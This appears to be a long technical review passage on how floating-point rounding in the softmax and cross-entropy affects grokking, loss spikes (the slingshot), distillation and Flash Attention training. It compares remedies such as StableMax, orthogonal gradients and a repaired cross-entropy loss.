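Prieto and colleagues conclude from their experiments that gradient descent leads to grokking by default, and that only softmax collapse prevents it. If so, networks should generalise without weight decay once the rounding error is gone. This is hard to test because most of the proposed remedies also change the loss or the direction of the updates, and either change could improve generalisation for reasons unrelated to rounding.

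### More digits in the softmax

Computing the softmax in float64 instead of float32 changes only the rounding, and it delays collapse from a margin of 16.6 to one of 36.7. A network can still reach the higher margin by scaling up its weights. For the three-layer network that Prieto and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, making every weight 25% larger is enough if the network has no biases and its wrong logits are equal. This helps explain why their networks with the smallest training set collapsed even in float64.

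### StableMax

Prieto and colleagues' own replacement for the softmax, StableMax, swaps the exponential for a function that grows much more slowly:

StableMax(z)ᵢ = s(zᵢ) / Σⱼ s(zⱼ),

where s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) for x < 0.

For the logits (9, −9, −9), s gives 10, 0.1 and 0.1. These are close enough in size to add without absorption, and the correct class gets a probability of 98%, compared with 99.999997% under the ordinary softmax. For logits of the form (x, −x, −x), absorption in float32 begins at x = 8.7 with the softmax and at about x = 5,800 with StableMax.

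With this loss and no weight decay, Prieto and colleagues' networks generalised on three grokking tasks. Their weights grew substantially as test accuracy rose, which shows that grokking does not require shrinking weights. The output weights also had a periodic structure similar to that of networks trained with weight decay.

However, StableMax gives a different loss from softmax even in exact arithmetic. It applies softmax after replacing each positive logit x with log(1 + x) and each negative one with −log(1 − x). Doubling the logits (9, −9, −9) divides the softmax loss by about 66 million but the StableMax loss by only 3.6, so the network gains far less from scaling its logits. Adding 9 to each of the original logits leaves the softmax unchanged but lowers the StableMax probability of the first class from 98% to 90%.

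StableMax may therefore help by avoiding collapse, weakening the incentive to scale up the logits, or both. The incentive matters because large logits delay generalisation even without collapse, as Truong found.

Prieto and colleagues also got networks to grok without weight decay by replacing the exponential with the polynomial 1 + x + x²/2, or by adding a penalty on the size of the logits. Dividing the logits by 100,000 only delayed collapse. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1, prevented collapse, but this was not enough for the network to generalise fully. They attribute this to a separate bias that label smoothing introduces.

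Other researchers have since used StableMax in grokking experiments. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), transformers trained with StableMax on 35% of a modular arithmetic table grokked after about 6,000 iterations, compared with on the order of 10,000 in earlier papers. There was no matched softmax run for a direct comparison.

### Removing the growth of the weights

Another remedy acts on the updates. Prieto and colleagues' optimiser ⊥Grad, pronounced "ortho-grad", removes the part of the gradient that lies along the current weights θ:

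∇⊥L = ∇L − (θ·∇L / θ·θ) θ.

With weights (3, 4) and gradient (−2, −1), for example, the fraction is −10/25 = −0.4, and the projected gradient is (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to the weights. In a homogeneous network, the projection removes naïve loss minimisation and keeps the part of the gradient that can change predictions. Mai (2026) points out in *Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics* that the weights can still grow a little, because a finite step along a tangent ends slightly outside the circle.

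A transformer trained in this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, with no initial period of overfitting. On addition, the method produced generalisation sooner than the best weight decay setting that Prieto and colleagues tried. Hedges (2025) proves in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration* that a simplified version of the method settles where the gradient is zero or parallel to the weights. At such a point, small changes to the weights can lower the loss only by rescaling them.

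Weight decay counters the same growth, but generalisation still comes late. Prieto and colleagues argue that this is because, early in training, scaling up the weights reduces the classification loss by more than it adds to the penalty on large weights, so the network overfits first.

The benefit of weight decay itself is easy to reproduce. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026), all five one-layer transformers trained with weight decay on addition modulo 113 grokked. None of the five trained without regularisation grokked, and they averaged 31% accuracy on unseen sums.

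Both methods limit the growth of the logits, so a network may generalise before rounding becomes a problem. Their success is good evidence that this growth harms generalisation, but it does not show how much of the harm comes from rounding and how much from the delay that large logits cause even in exact arithmetic.

### A cross-entropy that keeps the small terms

The cleanest test comes from Barron and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who rewrote the cross-entropy without changing its mathematical value. In terms of the margin m, the gradient for the correct logit has two equivalent forms:

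standard: 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1
rewritten: −e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

For the logits (9, −9, −9) in float32, the standard form gives a gradient of 0, as before. The rewritten form gives −3.05 × 10⁻⁸, because it keeps the small number in the numerator and rounding the denominator barely changes the result. This gradient is not lost until e⁻ᵐ underflows, at a margin m of about 87.

The loss must also be computed in a way that limits rounding error. The repaired program adds up the exponentials for the wrong classes separately and passes the total to log1p, a library function that computes log(1 + x) accurately for small x. Automatic differentiation then gives the correct class's logit a gradient equal to minus the sum of the other logits' gradients, as it should.

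Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, found an error in the first published version of the code. Maaz listed properties that any softmax should have, such as gradients that sum to zero, and used software to search for inputs that violate them. For PyTorch's standard softmax in float64, the software found the logits 0 and 37, just past the threshold of 36.7. For the repaired version, it found inputs that produced NaN gradients because every logit except the largest was effectively minus infinity.

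Such inputs are common in language models, which use minus infinity to stop a word from drawing on later words. The published code first took the logarithm of the total for the incorrect classes, and the logarithm of zero has no usable derivative. Maaz's version passes the total directly to log1p. Barron and colleagues have since corrected their paper. They say the code behind their experiments did not contain the error, and that an "over-eager agent" apparently introduced it while simplifying the code for publication.

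### Accuracy with the repaired loss

Barron and colleagues compared the losses on their transformers, which were trained with weight decay to do addition modulo 31. The table gives the average test accuracy (%) for three values of Adam's ε, with the variation across three to five runs, and then the final margins in the same order.

| Loss | Format | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ | Final margins |
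|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | bfloat16 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.2 | 98.9 ± 2.4 | 17.9; 27.4; 36.8 |
| Standard | bfloat16 | 93.3 ± 7.4 | 94.9 ± 4.9 | 94.2 ± 8.3 | 5.1; 5.6; 5.8 |
| Repaired | float32 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.6 ± 0.7 | 99.0 ± 2.3 | 17.9; 27.4; 36.8 |
| Standard | float32 | 94.3 ± 5.4 | 96.4 ± 5.1 | 96.5 ± 4.3 | 13.0; 15.1; 12.7 |
| Repaired | float64 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 1.1 | 99.0 ± 2.0 | 17.9; 27.4; 36.8 |
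| Standard | float64 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 97.2 ± 3.2 | 17.9; 27.4; 30.1 |
| Zero-sum projection | float32 | 97.9 ± 3.2 | 48.9 ± 2.6 | 49.3 ± 2.5 | 17.0; 18.9; 18.9 |
| StableMax | float32 | 97.3 ± 4.7 | 95.6 ± 2.0 | 97.3 ± 4.3 | 3,200; 5,661; 6,313 |
| StableMax | float64 | 97.4 ± 4.2 | 96.7 ± 5.3 | 95.6 ± 2.7 | 3,170; 21,252; 2,322 |

With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, float32 networks averaged 100.0% test accuracy with the repaired loss and 94.3% with the standard one. The repaired loss does as well in bfloat16 and float32 as the standard loss does in float64, which is strong evidence that rounding caused the shortfall. The size of the shortfall is less certain, because it amounts to about 27 of the roughly 480 test sums and results with the standard loss varied widely from run to run. But the repaired loss also did better at the other values of ε, in both formats.

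Barron and colleagues saw the same pattern at ε = 10⁻¹² on four modular arithmetic tasks, including this one. On all four, networks trained with the repaired loss in float32 matched those trained with the standard loss in float64 and reached 100% test accuracy.

StableMax did slightly worse than the repaired loss, and running it in float64 did not help, so the gap seems to come from the loss function itself.

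The zero-sum projection, which Liu and colleagues introduced to prevent loss spikes, subtracts the average logit gradient from each one. This makes the gradients sum to zero again but can't recover what rounding removed, because subtracting the same number from every gradient leaves their differences unchanged. With 31 classes and equal wrong logits, a small gradient step after collapse would still widen the margin at only 1/31 of the correct rate. At the two smaller values of ε, the margin stalled at 18.9, past the threshold, and test accuracy stayed below 50%.

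### The equilibrium margin

With the repaired loss, the final margins depend on ε and not on the number format. Barron and colleagues explain this as a balance between Adam's steps and weight decay. At each step AdamW lowers a weight θ by an amount proportional to

a/(√b + ε) + λθ,

where a is the running average of the weight's gradient, b is the running average of its square, and λ is the strength of weight decay. Once the weights stop changing, a equals the current gradient g and √b equals |g|. The two terms must then cancel, so

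|g|/(|g| + ε) = λ|θ|.

While |g| is much larger than ε, the left side is close to 1 however small the gradient has become. Adam keeps pushing at nearly full strength, and the margin keeps growing. When |g| falls below ε, the push weakens in proportion to the gradient, and weight decay can balance it at roughly |g| = ελ|θ|. After the network has fitted its training data, the gradient shrinks in proportion to e⁻ᵐ. Leaving out the constant factors gives e⁻ᵐ ≈ ε, and therefore

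m* ≈ log(1/ε).

For the three values of ε in the table, this predicts margins of 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8, close to the measured 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8. With a related optimiser and ε set to zero, the margin grew to about 81, where the float32 gradients underflowed. Without weight decay, nothing balances Adam's steps, and margins rose past log(1/ε).

The formula also explains why networks using the standard loss collapse in float32 with the default ε of 10⁻⁸. The equilibrium is then 18.4, just above the collapse threshold of 16.6, so the network collapses shortly before weight decay would have stopped its margin from growing. Raising ε to 10⁻⁷ lowers the equilibrium to 16.1, below the threshold, and according to Barron and colleagues the standard loss then settles without spikes.

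In float64, the default equilibrium is far below the threshold of 36.7, so the standard loss works well. Setting ε to 10⁻¹⁶ raises the equilibrium to 36.8, just above the threshold, and the standard loss does not reach the equilibrium even in float64.

### Does grokking happen by default?

These results support a weaker claim than the one Prieto and colleagues make. Rounding lowers test accuracy, and removing the rounding error recovers the lost accuracy, at least with weight decay. But networks with weight decay mostly generalise even with the standard loss function.

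The more direct test is to repair the loss without using weight decay. Barron and colleagues did this with a network that computes a² + b² modulo 97, and test accuracy reached 85%, compared with 23% for the standard loss after a spike. Rounding therefore caused most of the failure, but the repaired network still got 15% of unseen examples wrong. Longer training might have eliminated these errors.

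Lyu, Jin and colleagues found that plain gradient descent takes a very long time, so grokking can be the default in practice only for optimisers such as Adam, whose steps stay large as the gradient shrinks.

Rounding also does not explain why generalisation comes late. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, using weight decay and steps of fixed length. In all 20 runs, accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90% over a long stretch in which every training answer was correct and the training loss stayed positive, varying by less than 8%.

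They also prove that a network with specially constructed starting weights can go from 0% to 100% accuracy on unseen sums while staying far from collapse. Its loss stays within about 0.02 of log p, the loss of a uniform guess among p classes. At that loss the exponentials in the softmax are nearly equal, so none of them is lost to rounding when they are added.

Rounding seems to have sped up generalisation in one of Truong's experiments. Truong held the overall size of the weights 25% above its reference value and trained on addition modulo 59. In float32, 31% of the training examples collapsed, and the networks typically reached 90% test accuracy after about 25,400 steps. In float64, they had not reached it after 60,000 steps. With weights 15% above the reference value, no examples collapsed in either format, and the times were similar, at 12,750 and 12,160 steps. Truong treats the faster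 float32 result as spurious and leaves it out of the analysis. The result comes from a single setting, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that collapse only ever blocks generalisation.

### Images and text

Prieto and colleagues also tried their two remedies on ordinary tasks. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on three image datasets. They trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, for one pass through WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For text, they counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's five most likely choices.

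| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax loss | 87.17% | 59.98% | 69.33% | 60.48% |
| StableMax loss | 87.01% | 60.63% | 65.87% | 51.85% |
| ⊥Grad | 87.22% | 62.69% | 68.95% | 59.64% |

StableMax made little difference to accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 8.6 on WikiText. A network that gets about 30% of ImageNet images wrong is probably not confident enough for collapse to affect many of its training examples. StableMax would therefore have little rounding error to remove, but its change to the loss would still have its full effect.

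The creators of the reasoning models HRM and TRM chose StableMax anyway, for stability, according to *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026). That paper also tries variants meant to recover the softmax's accuracy. These replace x + 1, which StableMax uses for positive logits, with longer polynomial approximations to the exponential, up to the third or fifth power of x.

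⊥Grad gained 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 and lost less than one point on ImageNet and WikiText. Hedges tested it on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, with 20 runs per method. ⊥Grad reached 75.3% accuracy, against 75.2% for ordinary gradient descent, but its networks were slightly less confident. In a single run of 1,000 epochs, ⊥Grad did worse on clean images (65.8% against 70.5%) but better on average on corrupted ones.

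Mai's measurements suggest why the effect is so much smaller than in grokking tasks. With 500 MNIST images, 30% of them wrongly labelled, the projection raised a small convolutional network's test accuracy from 52% to 69%. With 48,000 images, the gradient was already nearly perpendicular to the weights, so the projection removed little. In Prieto and colleagues' grokking networks, by contrast, much of the update to the output layer only scaled the logits.

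## Loss spikes caused by rounding, and when they help

Once every training example has collapsed, the loss is exactly zero, but many networks trained without weight decay stay near zero loss for a while and then suddenly start getting training examples wrong. The loss jumps, falls back almost to zero, and later jumps again. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) described this cycle in *The Slingshot Mechanism* and called it the slingshot.

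### The slingshot cycle

The main example was a small transformer that learned division modulo 97, using Adam without weight decay. It fitted its training data by about step 300, but its test accuracy began to rise only after 100,000 steps. Meanwhile, the last layer's weights alternated between growing rapidly and levelling off, and the loss spiked each time they stopped growing. The network's internal features hardly changed while these weights grew, then changed quickly at each spike.

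The same cycle appeared in convolutional networks, vision transformers and even a six-layer linear network. It occurred with Adam, AdamW and the related optimiser RMSProp, but never with gradient descent.

Thilak and colleagues suspected that the curvature of the loss causes the spikes. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, they showed that a simplified Adam with step size η always converges if the curvature stays below 2ε/η. With the usual settings that limit is 2 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 2,000 for gradient descent with the same step size. They proposed that the weights grow until the curvature is too high for Adam, and its updates then move them abruptly elsewhere. The curvature they measured did peak at the spikes, but they said they had no satisfactory theory. In the journal version, *The Slingshot Effect* (Thilak et al., 2024), they still called for a revised theoretical analysis.

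Nanda and colleagues had meanwhile found a hint that slingshots have a numerical cause. Many of their one-layer transformers had no slingshots, unlike their two-layer ones, but they could produce slingshots in a one-layer transformer by computing the loss at lower precision. They reasoned that this rounds many gradients to zero, which widens the differences in scale that Adam has to handle.

### How rounding inflates the features

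In May 2026, Liu and colleagues worked out a full mechanism, which they call numerical feature inflation. It starts with softmax collapse, which sets the correct class's gradient to zero and leaves the other classes' gradients positive.

The last layer computes the logit of class k as W_k · h, where h is the list of features from the layer before and W_k is that class's row of weights. If g_k is the gradient for the logit, the gradient for the row is g_k h. Adding up the rows gives (Σ g_k) h. In exact arithmetic the logit gradients sum to zero, so gradient descent never moves the average row, W_G. After collapse they sum to r, the total probability on the wrong classes. With K classes and an average feature list μ_G, each step then changes the average row by

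W_G ← W_G − (ηr/K) μ_G.

The features receive a similar push. Their gradient is Σ g_k W_k, and the part that comes from the average row is (Σ g_k) W_G. This is zero in exact arithmetic and rW_G after collapse, so

μ_G ← μ_G − ηr W_G.

The two updates reinforce each other. The average row moves opposite to the average feature, and subtracting that row then makes the average feature larger, which pushes the row further away. The example below uses a single feature, four classes and an unrealistically large ηr of 0.2.

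| Steps | Average feature μ_G | Average row W_G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 1.01 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 1.47 | −0.56 |
| 50 | 58.7 | −29.3 |

Growth settles at a factor of 1 + ηr/√K per step, which is 1.1 here. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the average feature grew slowly until most examples had collapsed, then rapidly. The cosine between the average feature and the average row approached −1, as the equations predict.

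The speed depends on Adam. With ten classes and r = 3 × 10⁻⁸, gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 would need about 70 billion steps to double the two averages. But when gradients are far below ε, Adam acts like gradient descent with a step size of η/ε, which is 100,000 with the usual settings, so doubling takes about 730 steps.

The derivation assumes that all examples of a class have nearly the same features, that the classes are balanced and that r changes slowly. It also assumes that the features can move freely, although training can move them only by changing earlier weights. The derivation is for gradient descent. Adam scales each weight's gradient separately, so unless the gradients are well below ε, its updates need not sum to zero even in exact arithmetic.

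### From growth to a spike

Inflation alone does not change any prediction, because it adds the same large negative amount, W_G · μ_G, to every logit, and a shift shared by all logits does not affect the softmax. But the examples closest to the decision boundary have the largest r, so their features move fastest, and the features of each class spread out. Eventually an update that separates the classes on average can move an outlier closer to the boundary. The outlier's margin then falls below the collapse threshold, and its correct-class gradient becomes nonzero again. Liu and colleagues argue this step informally, since their theorem covers only the growth.

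Adam then turns the returning gradient into a large update, ηm/(√v + ε), where m and v are its running averages of the gradient and of the squared gradient. Liu and colleagues estimate the change with η = 0.001, ε = 10⁻⁸ and decay rates of 0.9 for m and 0.95 for v. The gradient is 3 × 10⁻⁹ before the spike and 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ when it returns:

m = 0.9 × 3 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ = 1.46 × 10⁻⁸
√v = √(0.95 × (3 × 10⁻⁹)² + 0.05 × (1.19 × 10⁻⁷)²) = 2.7 × 10⁻⁸
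change = 0.001 × 1.46 × 10⁻⁸ / (2.7 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴.

This agrees well with the measurements. At the spike, the changes to the last layer's weights clustered sharply around ±4 × 10⁻⁴. Other decay rates also gave changes of the size the formula predicts.

The formula is less accurate just before the spike. A steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ would produce changes of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, but the measured average change was about 10⁻⁵. Most weights must therefore have had a much smaller average gradient, nearer 10⁻¹⁰. Starting from that value, the formula still gives a final jump size of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ at the spike.

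A change of 4 × 10⁻⁴ is normal for Adam, whose steps early in training are often close to η. At the spike, however, many weights change by this much at once, and the features they multiply have become large. Liu and colleagues report feature vectors with a norm of around 100. With 512 features, changing every weight in a row by 4 × 10⁻⁴ can shift a logit by up to 0.9, not counting changes in earlier layers or later steps. The loss rises to the level of random guessing. The large gradients that follow raise v again, Adam's steps become proportionate, and the network refits its data.

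### Testing the explanation

Liu and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time and looked for late spikes.

| Change | Late spikes |
|---|---|
| Loss in float64, weights still in float32 | None |
| Zero-sum projection | None |
| Logits kept within 100 of the largest | Continue |
| Adam's ε raised to 10⁻⁶ | Less frequent |
| Adam's ε raised to 10⁻⁵ | None |
| Layer normalisation just before the last layer | Start earlier |
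| Batch normalisation inside the convolutional layers | Continue |
| Batch normalisation just before the last layer | None |
| Label smoothing | Curvature spikes instead |

The float64 result is the most direct evidence that rounding in the loss causes the spikes, because nothing else in the network changes. Keeping the logits within 100 of the largest prevents any exponential from underflowing to zero in float32, but the spikes continue, so absorption must be responsible.

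The zero-sum projection makes the logit gradients sum to zero again, which breaks the feedback loop, and the spikes disappear. But it also gives the correct class a small gradient again, which is K times too small if the wrong logits are equal. When an example falls back below the threshold, its gradient therefore grows by a factor of K instead of reappearing from zero. The test cannot fully separate the effect of breaking the loop from the effect of this more gradual return.

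Batch normalisation better separates the effect of collapse from that of μ_G. It subtracts the average of each feature over the batch, so placing it directly before the last layer removes μ_G. The network then stays fully collapsed at zero loss without spiking, so collapse alone is not enough to cause a spike in this setting. Batch normalisation inside the convolutional layers doesn't help, because a later ReLU makes the average positive again. Layer normalisation rescales each example separately, so it doesn't remove a direction that all the examples share.

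Spikes occurred in all 20 runs on CIFAR-10 with four architectures: a fully connected network, a vision transformer, and the convolutional network VGG11 with and without batch normalisation. They also occurred at every training set size from 200 to 50,000 images when each update used the whole set. ResNet18 did not spike. Liu and colleagues found that its r kept falling quickly, whereas in the other networks r levelled off before a spike. If r falls in proportion to one over the number of steps, for example, the loop produces polynomial rather than exponential growth. This explanation fits the theory, but they offered it after seeing the result and did not slow the fall in r to see whether ResNet18 would then spike.

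To find out whether the spikes required Adam, they switched to gradient descent with a step size of 100,000 once the loss had reached zero. The network spiked at about the same time as with Adam, but never recovered. Gradient descent can therefore start a slingshot if its steps are big enough, but the cycle repeats because Adam can shrink its steps afterwards.

Liu and colleagues also argue against the curvature explanation. They prove that under cross-entropy the curvature goes to zero as the network becomes certain of its training answers. The proof doesn't rule out curvature, because Adam's limit is only 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a small remaining curvature could exceed it. Better evidence comes from a network with layers only 20 units wide, which had spikes both early and late in training in float32 but only early ones in float64. Curvature can therefore cause loss spikes, but the late ones in this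 network came from rounding. Label smoothing makes curvature a cause again because it keeps the network from becoming certain.

### A simpler account

Barron and colleagues' repaired loss also removes the spikes, but they explain the spikes without the feedback loop. When every example in a batch has collapsed, the gradients almost vanish and Adam's v decays towards zero. Weight decay, or the small remaining gradients of the wrong classes, eventually pulls a few examples back below the threshold. Their correct-class gradients are then no longer zero, Adam divides them by a very small number, and the loss spikes.

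The two accounts agree on how the cycle begins and ends, but differ on what brings examples back below the threshold. Liu and colleagues' account requires the averages to grow exponentially, and they studied networks without weight decay. Barron and colleagues saw repeated spikes in networks with strong weight decay, which steadily lowers the margins whether or not the averages grow, so the loop is probably not necessary there. The batch normalisation result suggests that, without weight decay, the remaining gradients cause a spike mainly by inflating the averages. The simpler account may also fit the deep linear network better, because Liu and colleagues' theorem assumes ReLU and their experiments don't include linear networks.

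Slingshots may not require a decaying v either, since Thilak and colleagues saw them even with both of Adam's running averages switched off. Each step is then proportional to g/(|g| + ε), where g is the current gradient. With the default ε, a gradient of 10⁻⁹ produces 9% of a full step and one of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ produces 92%, so a returning gradient can still cause a sudden jump.

A similar cycle can arise without rounding. The LessWrong post *the slingshot helps with learning* describes networks trained on sparse parity, a task in which each input has 40 bits and the answer depends on whether an odd number of three hidden bits are 1. Some of the networks used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yŷ), where y is the correct answer, coded as 1 or −1, and ŷ is the output. This loss has no softmax, and it is zero even in exact arithmetic once yŷ is at least 1 for every example.

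With cross-entropy, rounding creates a region of exactly zero loss that the equations do not have. Once examples are in this region, weight decay shrinks the weights until an example crosses back out and its gradient returns. With AdamW's default decay rates for its running averages, the next step is about √10, or 3.2, times the usual size. Resetting AdamW's internal state just before a slingshot made it much milder in a network trained with cross-entropy. The post's author could not reproduce slingshots without weight decay, and suggests that several instabilities may look alike.

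### When spikes come with better accuracy

Slingshots often accompany generalisation. In Liu and colleagues' modular division experiment, test accuracy rose in steps, one at each spike, and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. Thilak and colleagues found that, without weight decay, networks grokked almost only at the onset of slingshots, though some networks had slingshots and did not grok. With ε at 10⁻⁵, no slingshots occurred, and the division network had not generalised after 500,000 steps.

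That last comparison does not isolate the effect of the spikes, because raising ε also makes Adam's steps much smaller once the gradients are tiny, which could delay generalisation by itself. Spikes are not necessary for grokking. Many of the one-layer transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay grokked without them. Thilak and colleagues also reached similar accuracy by normalising the features and the last layer's weights, which kept training stable with a suitable setting.

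Prieto and colleagues suggest that slingshots may help by preventing full collapse. A spike pushes examples back below the threshold, where their correct-class gradients work again and training can continue. On this view, the spike repairs damage done by rounding, so it could be better than staying collapsed but still worse than computing the loss accurately. Liu and colleagues propose instead that each spike moves the network to another region of the loss, where it may find a solution that generalises better. Liu and colleagues do not report test accuracy for the same division network with a float64 loss, which would show whether the spikes speed up generalisation or only restart it.

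Barron and colleagues suggest that, in networks with layer normalisation before the output and no weight decay, spikes help by accidentally lowering the effective learning rate, which a programmer could do on purpose. Scaling up the weights before the normalisation leaves the logits unchanged but makes each later step smaller relative to the weights. If a spike doubles the weights, a step of the same length turns them through only about half the angle.

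They give no experiment that tests this explanation directly, and it may not apply to the division result, because Liu and colleagues say they turned layer normalisation off in their main modular arithmetic experiments. If the run that reached 100% was one of these, its improvement needs another explanation.

The spikes were clearly harmful in the a² + b² networks of Barron and colleagues, which had neither layer normalisation nor weight decay. The standard and repaired losses gave the same results up to about step 1,250, when test accuracy was 61%. The standard loss then spiked and accuracy fell to 23%, whereas accuracy with the repaired loss eventually reached 85%. On a³ + b, a spike reduced accuracy from 60% to 21%. These runs set Adam's ε to 10⁻¹⁶, far below the default. Such a small ε lets Adam take large steps even when gradients are extremely small, which may have made the spikes more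 destructive.

### Exploitation or luck

In Foerster's 2017 network, evolution strategies scored each set of weights using the machine's actual floating-point arithmetic, so training could favour weights that exploited underflow. Gradient descent cannot favour useful slingshots in this way. Automatic differentiation does not account for the rounding that causes the spike, and the spike raises the training loss, so any benefit to test accuracy is a side effect.

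The jump may not be entirely random, though, because the returning gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins, and its direction might carry useful information about them. The LessWrong post tests this on 100 sparse parity runs with cross-entropy, comparing each slingshot with a jump of the same size in a random direction. The table gives the median change in log test loss, where more negative is better.

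| Interval | Median change |
|---|---|
| With a slingshot | −0.438 |
| With a random jump | −0.369 |
| With neither | −0.039 |

Slingshots did significantly better than ordinary training over the same number of steps, but not significantly better than random jumps. Most of the benefit in this task therefore seems to come from moving the weights a long way, in almost any direction. The runs used weight decay and a very small network, and the author did not repeat them with a float64 loss, so some of these slingshots may not have involved rounding.

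## Rounding effects in language models and other larger networks

Every question in modular arithmetic has one right answer, so a network can learn to assign almost all the probability to the right answer for every training example. Text is less predictable, and a language model's predictions remain uncertain for most of the words it trains on. But some words are predictable enough for softmax collapse to occur, and rounding can also disrupt training at other steps in large networks.

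### Collapse on predictable words

Liu and colleagues trained a GPT language model with 110 million parameters on web pages, using bfloat16 for most operations and float32 for the loss. Each training step covered about 130,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and about 4,000 of them, or 3%, had a loss of exactly zero. The tokens that most often had zero loss included the full stop, the comma, "to", "of", "example", "org" and "last". The last three are not especially common, but they often appear in fixed phrases on web pages. For instance, "org" follows "example" in a standard placeholder address, and forms with a field for a first name usually have one for a last name too.

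Collapse on some examples does not always cause slingshots. When Liu and colleagues trained the image network VGG11 in batches of 256, about half the examples had collapsed after a million steps, but the loss did not spike. The other examples still had working gradients, which kept Adam's running averages from decaying.

In the GPT, collapse removes very little of the gradient. If the program adds the small exponentials together first, each collapsed token loses a correct-class gradient of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in float32. The total loss for 4,000 collapsed tokens is at most about 0.00024, while a single token predicted with 99% probability has a gradient of 0.01. In the grokking experiments, however, nearly every example had collapsed, and there was little other gradient to learn from.

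The precision of the loss still made a large difference to the logits. After 100,000 steps the mean logit was 183 with a float32 loss and 498 with a float64 loss. This is the reverse of the image results, where preventing numerical feature inflation slowed the growth of the logits.

Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to word frequencies. Their image datasets had equal numbers of examples per class, but in text a few tokens are far more common than the rest. The rows of the output layer lean towards these tokens, so the average row can be large even in exact arithmetic. The average feature then grows in the same direction as the average row, which raises the logits. Collapse pushes the two in opposite directions, which partly limits this growth. Computing the loss in float64 removes that limit.

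Subtracting the average row stabilised the logits, which supports the first half of this explanation. The second half is less certain, because a float64 loss changes the rounding for every token, including those that have not collapsed. A higher mean logit can reduce precision, although it does not itself change any prediction. If the output layer stores its logits in bfloat16, neighbouring values are 1 apart near 183 and 2 apart near 498.

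Earlier work at Google had reported mean logits drifting towards minus infinity, as expected from numerical feature inflation. Liu and colleagues could not reproduce this drift in GPT-2 models, either in PyTorch or in the Google code that the earlier experiments were based on. They suspect the drift depends on Google's software and chips, or on details missing from the published description.

Barron and colleagues consider margins as extreme as those in their own experiments "uncommon in standard large-scale training", but reinforcement learning may be an exception. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the same rounding error affected about 30–40% of tokens during language model training, often in chat formatting or programming syntax. The share is probably higher than in standard training because the model trains on its own output, which consists mostly of tokens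 it gave high probability. The paper's remedy is to recompute the gradients of the most probable tokens in float64.

### A student that drifts from its teacher

A different rounding error affects distillation, which trains a student network to match the probabilities of a teacher network. The gradient for each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. A student that starts as an exact copy of its teacher should therefore have a gradient of zero and never change.

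Barron and colleagues tested this with a two-layer network that had learned addition modulo 53. Standard software computes the teacher's probabilities with the softmax, but computes the student's by exponentiating their logarithms. The two methods are mathematically equivalent but round differently, which leaves a small gradient that the Adam optimizer then scales up.

| Format of the calculation | Leftover gradient | Outcome over 2,000 steps |
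|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | About 10⁻³ | The student drifts away and its test accuracy falls |
| float32 | About 10⁻⁸ | The student moves away at first, then stays very close to the teacher |
| float64 | About 10⁻¹⁷ | Updates are too small to change the float32 weights |

The repaired loss calculates the gradient from the differences between the two networks' logits. These differences are all zero for an exact copy, so the student stayed at 100% accuracy in every format.

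The standard method is also inaccurate when the teacher and student differ slightly. In one float32 example, the teacher's logits are (2, 1, 0), and the student's first two logits differ from the teacher's by 0.0000001. The standard method computes a gradient for the second logit that is about a third of the correct size, and its gradient for the third logit has the wrong sign.

The same subtraction occurs when training penalises a language model for differing from a reference model. Barron and colleagues did not test that case, and they say such tiny gaps between student and teacher are uncommon in large-scale training too.

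### Errors with a consistent sign in Flash Attention

Rounding can also make the training of a language model fail completely. In a transformer, attention lets each token use information from the tokens before it. The network scores the earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes a weighted sum of lists of numbers called value vectors. Flash Attention is a widely used program that computes attention in blocks to save memory. Mathematically, it gives the same result as standard attention.

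For more than two years, users reported that GPT-2 models trained with Flash Attention in bfloat16 learned normally for several thousand steps before the loss suddenly exploded. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) traced the cause by replaying the same training batches and changing one calculation at a time. Processing everything in a single block did not prevent the failure. Using standard attention in only the second layer prevented it, as did computing only the weighted sum of value vectors in float32.

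The problem arises when two scores tie for the largest. Subtracting the largest score, as is usual, then gives both tokens a weight of exactly 1, before a later division makes the weights sum to 1. Their values therefore enter the sum unchanged, as bfloat16 numbers. For example, if the two values are −2.34375 and −2.359375, their sum, −4.703125, lies exactly halfway between the bfloat16 numbers −4.6875 and −4.71875. Over many such sums, the rule for rounding halfway cases would round up about as often as down.

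But the other tokens also contribute small amounts, and most values were negative in the features that caused the failure. These contributions push the total just past the halfway point, so it always rounds to the more negative number. In Qiu and Yao's example, the exact total is −4.70399, which rounds to −4.71875, an error of about −0.015. When the sum of the two large values fits in bfloat16, rounding discards only the small contributions. That error is positive but much smaller, so the average error is negative.

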